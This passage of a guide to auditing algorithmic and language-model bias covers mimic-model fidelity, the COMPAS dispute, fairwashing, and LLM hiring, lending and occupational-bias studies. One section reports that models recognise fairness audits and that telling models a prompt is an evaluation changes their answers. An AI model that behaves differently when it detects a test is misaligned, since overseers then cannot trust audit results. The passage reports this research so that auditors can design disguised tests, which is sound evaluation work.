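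GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and usually listed it first. However, the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. About 15% of the reported problems could not be found in the models at all.

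Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that doctors would not expect. The eight unaltered models yielded 601, which the researchers checked against the outcomes of patients who joined the trial later. Those outcomes supported only 11% of the relationships, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. When the researchers first discarded relationships that the original patients' outcomes didn't support, the share rose to 33%.

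## Judging whether the transparent copy can be relied on

A mimic model is useful to an auditor only if its scores are close to those of the model it copies. Researchers call this fidelity. When fidelity is low, the copy may be too simple, or the auditor may lack information that the company's model uses. High fidelity isn't enough to make the copy reliable, because the few people whose scores it gets wrong may all belong to one group.

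### Measuring fidelity

For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, fidelity is the share of people for whom the copy gives the same answer as the model. For scores, Tan and colleagues use the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the copy's score and the model's. The auditor should calculate either figure on people left out of the copy's training data, because a flexible copy can memorise the scores it was trained on.

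Tan and colleagues compared their additive copies with a simpler type of model and a more complex one.

| Score | Scale | Linear copy | Additive copy | Additive copy with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-Frisk weapon formula | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

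A random forest is hard to interpret but can represent almost any pattern, so it gives a rough idea of how well the recorded features can predict the score. It predicted the Chicago score clearly better than the additive copies did, which suggests the additive form misses part of how that score works. For COMPAS it did no better, so a more complicated copy would probably not help.

An error of 2 points on a ten-point scale is large. If the ten scores were equally common, giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 2.87. A standard measure called R² compares the two:

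R² = 1 − (copy's error / error from giving everyone the average)² = 1 − (2.0/2.87)² = 0.51

The copy would then explain only about half of the variation in COMPAS scores. By comparison, the formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote to copy stroke models had an average R² of 0.976, according to Liu and Yang. An analyst's formulas were much shorter, with only 42 terms, and still reached 0.959. But Astra and the analyst both had every input the stroke models used, and nobody outside the company has every input to COMPAS.

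### Why a faithful copy can misstate the gap

Suppose a copy of the lender's model gives the same answer as the original for 1,900 of the 2,000 borrowers, a fidelity of 95%. How reliably the copy shows the original's bias depends on which 100 borrowers get different answers.

| The copy's mistakes | Flagged in Group A | Flagged in Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
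| 50 missed flags in each group | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| 100 missed flags in Group B | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 50 extra flags in Group A, 50 missed flags in Group B | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

The effect on error rates can be larger. If all 100 missed flags in Group B were for borrowers who repaid, the copy's false positive rate for the group would be 17% instead of 33%. The gap between the groups would appear to be 7 points instead of 23.

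Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general rule for selection rates. If an error is the copy's answer minus the model's, with a flag counting as 1 and no flag as 0, then:

copy's gap − model's gap = average error in Group B − average error in Group A

Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out within a group, so a copy can be wrong about many people and still show the right gap between groups. The same is true for false positive rates, except that only mistakes about borrowers who repaid count.

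Balagopalan and colleagues trained their own models on four datasets and copied them with additive models and small decision trees. On the recidivism data, the racial group with the lowest fidelity was within one percentage point of the average. But the gap was 13.5 points when an additive model copied a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority. Training the decision trees on equal numbers of people from each group did not reliably help.

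Tan and colleagues include race and sex as features in the mimic model, so its errors should roughly average out to zero for each race and each sex, even if the model is inaccurate in other ways. An auditor who uses their method should therefore also check combinations, such as Black women under 25. The auditor should calculate error rates from the company's own outputs and use the mimic model only to look for causes.

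### Testing for missing features

The copies of COMPAS might have been poor because they were trained on too few people. To check, Tan and colleagues added another 3,000 people from ProPublica's data who had scores but no recorded outcomes, which they could do because training a copy requires only scores. This reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1, so the amount of data made little difference.

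They then tested whether the data lacked features that COMPAS uses. Suppose COMPAS gives higher scores to people with a drug problem, but the auditor's table doesn't record drug problems. The mimic model will then underestimate those people's scores. If drug problems also lead to rearrest, the outcome model will make larger mistakes about the same people. The test therefore measures the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors.

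The 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while the intervals for the other three scores all lay between 0 and 0.03. Together with the failure of the random forest, this is good evidence that ProPublica's data lack something important. The correlation can't show how much is missing, because rearrest depends so much on chance that even an important feature would produce a small correlation.

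The test finds only features that both affect the score and predict the outcome. If the lender penalised applicants for an irrelevant detail, such as their email provider, the mimic model would make mistakes but the outcome model would not. The test would therefore miss the penalty, even though a bias audit is meant to find unjustified penalties.

A correlation could also appear without any missing feature if both models make their largest errors for people of medium risk. An auditor could rule this out by recording whether each prediction was too high or too low. If people who score higher than the mimic model predicts are also rearrested more often than the outcome model predicts, the company's model probably draws on useful information that is missing from the table.

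### What a race curve can show

Missing features can also create a race effect in the copy even when the original model doesn't use race. Suppose the lender's model adds 2 points to the risk score of anyone without savings, and 60% of Group B but only 20% of Group A have no savings. If the auditor's table doesn't record savings, and nothing else in it reveals them, the copy will assign the average difference of 2 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.8 points to group membership, as extra risk for Group B. Recorded features correlated with race can have a similar effect if the copy represents them badly, for instance by fitting a straight line to age when the real relationship is curved.

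The outcome model provides some protection. If people without savings default as often as the 2 points imply, the outcome model will also show a difference of about 0.8, and subtracting the curves will leave almost nothing. If their higher default rate justifies only 1 point, the outcome model will show 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 will show that the lender's model is too harsh on Group B. The auditor still won't know that savings are the reason. Missing features also flatten the outcome model's curves slightly, so a very small remaining difference may mean nothing.

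### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues think an earlier additive copy of COMPAS, evidently the one by Tan and colleagues, had the right form, but they reject its results because questionnaire answers were missing. The general COMPAS score draws on 26 questionnaire items, plus the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. Even after adding court records to ProPublica's data, Rudin and colleagues had only the 4 items on criminal involvement and none of the 22 on work, education and drug use.

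With so much information missing, a copy can't show how COMPAS calculates a score. The missing information matters less when comparing scores with real outcomes. Tan and colleagues' finding that COMPAS overstates the risk from Black defendants is about average scores among people with the same recorded characteristics, so it can be true whatever else COMPAS takes into account.

Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction had mixed success. The COMPAS practitioners' guide gives a formula in which the violence score falls in a straight line with age, but the age curve the researchers estimated from real scores was not straight. They concluded that ProPublica's regression, which assumed a straight line, could not show that race raised the score.

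Northpointe replied that the formula in the guide was "a clearly informal description". Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and take it as a sign that they were right about age. But Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became clearer, so using the wrong feature probably explains part of their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history.

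Another approach is to examine every copy that fits about equally well instead of choosing one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) does this for a flexible class of models that predict COMPAS scores. It measures how much a copy's error grows when race and sex are shuffled at random among defendants. The increase could be anywhere from zero to 56%, depending on the copy. The paper concludes that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one. An auditor who published only one of these copies could therefore report in good faith either that race and sex matter or that they don't.

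### Why the auditor should build the copy

A company could exploit this freedom by publishing a copy that makes its model look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that this is possible. They trained a model to predict income and found a readable copy that matched 91% of the model's answers but had less than half the model's gap in selection rates between men and women.

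Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found the same problem across four datasets and several measures of fairness. The misleading copies were nearly as faithful as honest ones. They also remained faithful for people whose data was not used to build them, so an auditor could not expose such a copy just by checking its overall fidelity on new cases.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, instead compare fidelity across groups. In their experiments, fidelity varied significantly more between groups in deliberately misleading copies than in honest ones. But an honest copy's fidelity can also vary between groups, as the law school example shows. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) accepts that some variation is inevitable and that detection can't eliminate the problem.

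The auditor should therefore ask the company for scores rather than an explanation of them, and build the copy independently. Auditors can also favour a convenient result, so they should choose the type of copy in advance and report how much the gap varies among copies with similar fidelity.

### Copies of language models' decisions

Language models are harder to copy because they take free text as input instead of a fixed set of features. *LAMP* (2025) takes the factors that a language model gives as reasons for its decision and uses them to build a simple model of how it would decide similar cases. In tests, these simple models could predict how the language model's answers would change when the researchers altered the description of a case. Each copy applies only to cases similar to the original, so it can't describe how the language model treats a whole group.

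Researchers also study open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is justified, using eleven models that included versions of Llama, GPT and Gemini. They asked yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair, one model's confidence explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but its changes in confidence explained only 45% of the variation in the other's changes. Models that agreed on an answer therefore often relied on different parts of the text.

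Even the agreement on answers was partly superficial. Agreement between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 66% across all questions, but only 42% on questions whose correct answer was yes and 35% on those whose correct answer was no. The models agreed largely because both could tell the two kinds of question apart.

Similarly, a copy of the lender's model may look faithful because both models can tell obvious defaulters from obviously safe borrowers. Measuring fidelity only among borrowers who repaid is a harder test, and more relevant to the false positive rate.

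Chlenski and colleagues could not include Claude or GPT-5 models, because these don't provide the probabilities that the method needs. The models they tested are also well behind the best now available, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems.

### Inspecting the model without a copy

An auditor who can query a model can also measure a feature's indirect influence, using a method that Philip Adler and colleagues published in 2016. To test for the influence of race, the auditor alters the other features, such as address, until they no longer reveal race, then measures how much the model's accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the model relied on information linked to race.

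Altering applications and having the company's model score them tests that model directly, so the result doesn't depend on how faithful a copy is. But it doesn't show whether the model gave the altered information more weight than the outcomes justify, and some of the altered applications may describe people who could not exist. Someone who has only a table of past scores also can't use this method.

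An auditor can also use queries to check a copy. If renting raises the risk score in the copy, the auditor can change "owner" to "renter" in some applications and see whether the lender's model gives them higher scores. Liu and Yang recommend checking every reported problem this way. They also found that access to a model's weights made copies only slightly more accurate. GPT-6 Astra's copies of two neural networks had an average R² of 0.947 when it could only query them, and 0.951 when it could also read their weights.

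An auditor with full access can copy some models perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Vidal and Schiffer's method for converting a model made of many decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer in every case. Fidelity is then no longer a concern, but the conversion can require a great deal of computation, and the tree may be too large for anyone to read.

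### Using a transparent model from the start

Rudin and colleagues would rather replace secret models than copy them. They argue that simple models predict reoffending as accurately as complex ones, including in Broward County. One such model predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that simple models lose little accuracy. Their additive outcome model for the COMPAS data had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for a random forest.

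A transparent model also makes mistakes easier to challenge. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show how the error had affected his score. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the scoring process, but the people being scored do not. In a supportive reply excerpted in Duke Law's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, the law professor Brandon Garrett adds that judges don't understand the calculation any better than the defence does.

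*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, another reply, describes Rudin and colleagues as putting transparency ahead of other forms of fairness. A transparent model can still be unfair in other ways. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Anyone could easily understand that model, but they would still need data on real outcomes to discover that its error rates differ by race.

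## Auditing language models against reference data

A lending model's flag always means that it predicts default, so an auditor can check the flag against the repayment record. A loan officer could ask a general-purpose language model whether to lend, how likely the borrower is to default, or how ten applicants rank, and the answers might conflict. The auditor therefore has to choose the task, write the question and find reference data that match it.

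An auditor can use repayment records to check a model's answer to "How likely is this borrower to default within three years?" but not to "Should the bank approve this loan?", because a bank can have other reasons to refuse someone who would repay. The question should also name the country and the period, since default rates vary with both.

The model's training data may also include the reference answers. ProPublica's COMPAS data, for example, have been online since 2016. A model that has memorised part of a dataset will look more accurate on it than on new cases. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new résumés for current job postings.

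### Predictions about individual people

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned records from a US census survey into questions. Each question described a person by ten characteristics, including age, sex and race, and asked whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers put these questions to 17 language models, told them in the prompt that the survey covered US residents in 2018, and compared their answers with the real incomes of 160,000 people.

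Each model answered two versions of the question. The multiple-choice version used the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, averaged over both orders of the answers because models tend to favour one position. The other version asked the model to state the probability as a number. The table shows four of the models, all tuned to follow instructions, and a conventional model trained on 1.5 million survey records. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of high earners across ten score bands.

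| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Conventional model | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

The language models were fairly good at ranking people by income, but many of their probabilities were badly wrong. When asked multiple-choice questions, the tuned models were overconfident and often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Asking for a number instead made GPT-4o mini's estimates much more accurate but slightly worsened Yi's. An auditor who tested only one format could reach the wrong conclusion about a company that used the other.

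Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest racial gaps. Among people equally likely to have a high income, Mixtral scored Black people an average of 0.17 lower than Asian people, and Yi scored them an average of 0.13 lower. If a lender used Mixtral's scores and approved everyone above 0.5, a Black applicant could be refused with a score of 0.45 while an Asian applicant equally likely to have a high income was approved with 0.62. Some models without instruction tuning instead overestimated Black people's incomes relative to other groups.

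The overall calibration error can miss such a gap. Suppose 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups, receive a score of 50%, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other have high incomes. Then 50% of all 1,000 people have high incomes, so the overall error is zero, although the score is off by 10 percentage points for each group.

These models are now well out of date, and few newer audits use real outcomes for individuals. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used records from a charity that works with homeless people. They asked Llama models to predict the best housing that each of 471 clients would reach by 2021, from staying on the street to permanent supportive housing. For each of the four outcomes, they compared the share of cases the models predicted correctly in each racial group and each sex with the overall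 share.

| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no extra training | 23% | 1 point | 11 points |
| Llama 70B, trained on past outcomes | 70% | 7 points | 21 points |
| The same, with summaries of staff notes | 69% | 2 points | 10 points |
| The same, with summaries and a hint about the most useful feature | 69% | 6 points | 47 points |
| Random forest | 61% | 7 points | 17 points |

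The first row has the smallest average gap because the model performed almost equally badly for everyone. Random guessing among four outcomes would be right 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the summaries made the trained model fairer, but the evidence is weak because they tested on only 15% of the clients, about 71 people. With four men to every woman, around 14 of those clients were women, spread over four outcomes, so one woman could change a rate by 20 points or more. The jump from 10 to 47 points, with no change in accuracy, may be mostly chance.

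An auditor can also ask a model to answer survey questions as a particular person would, then compare its answers with that person's own. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) does this using detailed information about each participant. The models' answers tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. A company that replaced its customer surveys with such a model would therefore misjudge its poorer customers more often than its richer ones.

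### Hiring decisions as the truth

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models with Match Score, a model sold by Eightfold, which employs all the researchers. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and counted a candidate as successful if the employer took them forward, for example by interviewing or hiring them. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés before any model processed them.

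Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the language models. It also had the smallest racial gap in the share of candidates who scored at or above the median. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the best language model on this measure, DeepSeek R1, had 0.809. GPT-4o scored men and women at or above the median at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 0.997, but its lowest racial ratio was 0.774, between Native American candidates at 59% and Asian candidates at 77%. Black and white candidates were much closer, at 66% and 69%.

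The accuracy figures measure how well each model predicted employers' decisions, which may be biased. They can't show who would have done the job well. If the recruiters saw Match Score's ratings while choosing candidates, the ratings may have influenced the outcomes, which would make Match Score look more accurate.

For their fairness comparison, Anzenberg and colleagues used only scoring rates, although they had the outcome data to calculate how often each model gave a low score to successful candidates from each group. If employers also took Asian candidates forward more often, GPT-4o's higher scores for them might reflect the recorded outcomes. An independent auditor with the same data could check this in an afternoon.

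### Generated workers and labour statistics

When a model generates a story or an invented person, the auditor has no individual outcome to check, but can generate many examples and compare them with population statistics. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. They gave GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium the same short instruction to generate a profile for someone in a named occupation in the United States. Each request started a new conversation, so a model could not adjust a profile to offset earlier ones. They then compared each group's share of the profiles with its share of the workforce in the 2023 US labour statistics.

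An average gap over all occupations mixes two kinds of error. A model might show too few women everywhere, or it might exaggerate existing differences by showing too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones. A regression can separate the two. In simplified form:

share in profiles = median share + shift + slope × (actual share − median share)

The median share is the group's actual share of workers in the median occupation. The shift is the error at that point, and a slope above 1 means that differences from the median are exaggerated. Suppose the median occupation is 36% women, the shift is zero and the slope is 1.5. An occupation that is really 56% women would appear as 66%, and one that is 16% women would appear as 6%. Van der Linden and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, which keeps every predicted share between 0% and 100%.

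| Group | Average gap, all occupations | Shift at the median occupation | Slope compared with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points | +2.10 |
| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 points | +0.17 |

For Asian workers, the gap is small at the median occupation but much larger on average, because the models overrepresented them in certain jobs. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 percentage points. For Black workers, the slope is close to zero, so their share of the profiles hardly rose in occupations where they are more common. The regression implies that at the median occupation, where about 11% of workers are Black, about 0.3% of the profiles were of Black workers.

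Part of the White shortfall comes from the reference data. The labour statistics count a White Hispanic worker as both White and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of profiles. The four average gaps for race add up to −11 points, which is roughly the size of this overlap. Even a representative set of workers with one label each would therefore fall about 11 points short in total, probably mostly in the White share. A large White shortfall remains after accounting for this overlap.

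The shift for women is also doubtful. When each model was analysed separately, three showed 7 to 11 points too many women at the median occupation, and only Gemini showed too few, by 8 points. The combined estimate is oddly close to Gemini's.

Much of the exaggeration in gender comes from models repeating the same answer. In a typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender. A model that always gives the most likely answer will portray a workforce that is 64% men as 100% men, even if its underlying probabilities are accurate. But the repeated gender was not always the majority in the real workforce. Only 23% of US chefs are women, yet women made up most of the chefs in all four models' profiles.

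Variety does not guarantee accuracy either. Gemini's profiles had nearly as much racial variety within each occupation as the real workforce, but Gemini had the largest shortfall of White workers, 44 points at the median occupation. DeepSeek had the most repetitive racial labels and the smallest shortfall, 18 points. All these figures come from one wording of the request, and asking for "a typical" or "a random" engineer might change them.

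### Where the skew enters during training

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines the stage of training at which such gaps appear. It uses OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer publishes its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Developers first train the base model to continue text, then train it on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can grade.

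The researchers asked each version for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender, then compared the share of women in the stories with 2025 US labour statistics. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first of these stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If women appeared in 50% of the base model's stories about an occupation, that share would rise to 76% after the third stage, and a share of 5% would rise to 14%.

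The later training raised the share of women across occupations but left the stereotypes in place. Carpenters remained overwhelmingly male, and most nurses and secretaries were women. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the final share of women was above the real share. The example answers did not explain the change, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men.

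Some of the first increase, measured from the base model, may come from a difference in prompts. The base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, but asked the later versions directly. The later increases don't have this problem, but they are smaller, and the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap.

Another language model labeled the gender of the person in each story. Where the researchers had specified the gender, its label matched 90.5% of the time and was the opposite gender 5.5% of the time. Auditors who use machine-made labels should check whether such mistakes are equally common for men and women.

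### Statistics as a description and as a goal

Both studies treat the labour statistics as a description of the workforce and warn that matching them doesn't prove a model is fair. The statistics reflect past discrimination, so a model that reproduces them also reproduces the effects of that discrimination. Van der Linden and colleagues add that some departures from the statistics may be welcome, such as showing more women as engineers, because people find it easier to imagine themselves in a job when they see others like them doing it.

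The difficulty is clearer with pay. In the 25 occupations with enough data, the median pay gap in the labour statistics was $7,592 a year in men's favour. Three of the four models usually gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries. Identical salaries do not accurately describe US pay, but few people would want a careers website to suggest lower salaries for women. However, a woman who asks what her male colleagues are likely to earn needs the real figure.

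Matching the statistics is a sensible goal for some uses. A company that tests a product on generated customers needs roughly the right mix of people, and would learn little about Black workers from profiles that almost never include them. The auditor has to decide what the output is for before calling a difference an error.

In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to measure factual accuracy and fairness separately. They start with 19 US statistics, such as unemployment, crime and life expectancy. Factual questions ask which group has the highest or lowest rate, and the factuality score is the share of correct answers. Other questions describe a situation, such as a supermarket security guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The researchers want the model to answer these at random, because a group's crime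 rate is weak evidence about any one person in a shop.

Part of the fairness score measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups, from 0 if the model always names the same group to 1 if it names each equally often. Huang and colleagues prove that this conflicts with accuracy. If a model gives the factually correct answer a share *a* of the time and has *k* groups to choose from, the highest possible score for an even spread is:

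−[ (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)) + *a* × log *a* ] / log *k*

With four groups, a model that is always correct scores 0 for spread, and one that is correct 70% of the time scores at most 0.68. Only a model that chooses at random, which is correct 25% of the time, can score 1.

The two scores conflict when they come from the same answers. A model can avoid this by giving the correct group when asked for a statistic and choosing evenly among groups when asked about individuals. The researchers want roughly this behavior, and GPT-4o came closest to it among the six language models they tested.

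The second part of the fairness score compares a model's answers about the highest rate with its answers about the lowest. If they are distributed identically, the model gets full marks for this part. The two parts are combined as:

fairness = spread + consistency − spread × consistency

A model that names a man every time scores 0 for spread but 1 for consistency, so its fairness score is a perfect 1. The reasoning is that such a model doesn't link men specifically with good or bad outcomes. But if a question asked who was most likely to have shoplifted, the answer could still be unfair to a man wrongly picked out. An auditor should therefore report spread and consistency separately.

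### Changing only a name

Many audits of language models change a name or another sign of group membership and compare the answers, which avoids the question of whether either answer is correct. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications for about 6,000 real US job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The models answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

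Only pairs in which the two candidates received different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Across all 24,024 pairs, this is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

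Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then improved. Three of the four OpenAI models fit this pattern: the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024, and was close to zero in 2026. The fourth, GPT-oss-120b, showed no significant gap. But the panel has only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the claim that a whole generation favoured white applicants is based on that model alone.

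In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In 40,726 requests, the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts for every combination of format and field. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

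A small bias could still exist. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, and the uncorrected interval, 0.002 to 0.092, just excluded zero. To test what the audit could detect, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. After collecting more data, they could rule out ranking penalties for Black names of more than about 0.05 positions in hiring, 0.13 in lending, and 0.23 in triage.

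Names are also a weak signal of race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses real US mortgage applications and changes the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood while keeping the finances the same. Three of four small open models refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help, and across models they widened the gap in refusals that gave the vague reason "Other". These models are smaller and older than the five Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so the two studies' results could differ because of the models or because of the signal. Either way, a bank could not use the null result for names to rule out bias based on addresses.

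### When the format matters more than the person

In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. This was about twice the largest demographic difference in those rankings, although there isn't enough data to establish that it was reliably larger. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically or by date, the order could affect them as much as any bias the audit was designed to find.

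In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four models to assess 210 résumés in six ways. Numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more clearly than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two résumés, their order often affected its choice. The researchers found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

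Even the way answer choices are displayed can change a fairness score. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) identifies ten equally reasonable ways to display them, and avoids having to pick one by omitting the list and asking for reasons before an answer. That may suit an audit of conversation, but an employer whose software requests a score out of ten needs an audit of that request. For the same reason, Hartmann and colleagues warn that the bounds from BAFA, their method for auditing with fewer queries, apply only to the measure, cases and date of the audit.

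Testing several wordings can introduce new mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran tested changed instructions on a smaller sample, in which the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. This made the new wording appear to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

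### Models that recognise an audit

Four applications that are identical except for the names look like a test rather than ordinary work. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of open-ended answers and in every multiple-choice answer. The models also ranked all four applicants equally in every case.

The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those comparisons as bias tests just as often, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. A tie may simply be the correct answer when applicants are otherwise identical. This kind of test therefore can't show how the models would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

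The researchers' disguised test mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each position in the list. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of these requests, the models called them fairness tests only 2% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose that answer 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *EvalDetectBench*, where a question that detects test recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

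Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's own values affect its answers to unrelated questions. Telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation sharply reduced this bias in almost every model tested. The study did not measure demographic bias, but the same could happen in a demographic audit. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. An auditor can't assume either result for a new model, so disguised test cases are safer.

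### What real outcomes add

A name test can't show which of the two answers was right, and it can miss bias that has other causes. In the Eightfold comparison, no model received names, yet every language model had a lowest racial impact ratio of about 0.81 or less. Those gaps came from the rest of the résumé, so a name test would not have found them. Only outcome data could show whether the gaps reflected real differences in suitability.

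Castleman and colleagues partly make up for the lack of real outcomes by constructing cases with a known answer. They start with a résumé that meets a job's requirements, then remove qualifications or add ones the employer would prefer, so that one candidate in the pair has all of the other's qualifications and more. In other pairs, the candidates are equally qualified and differ only in signs of race and gender, so the correct response is to choose neither.

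When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by three, it did so in 98% to 99%. In most of their mistakes, the nine models declined to choose. In equal pairs where an award or membership revealed the candidates' race and gender, the models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time and the other groups 24% of the time on average. But when one candidate was better, the error rates were similar for all groups, which a test using only equal candidates would not have shown.

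These cases are easier than most hiring decisions, where each candidate has some strengths that the other lacks. When the résumés were based on real ones, the models chose the better-qualified candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often. Even then, the known answer concerns only qualifications on paper, and the better-qualified candidate may not do the job better.

The lender's auditor knows how all 2,000 loans ended, so they could combine both methods. The auditor would send each application to the language model twice, with a different name each time, in the wording and format the loan officers use. They could then compare the answers with the repayment record to get each group's error rates, and compare the two versions to see how much of any gap the names caused. If changing the name changed the answer for 40 borrowers and 30 of them had repaid, the record would also show that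 the less favourable answer was wrong in 30 cases and right in 10.
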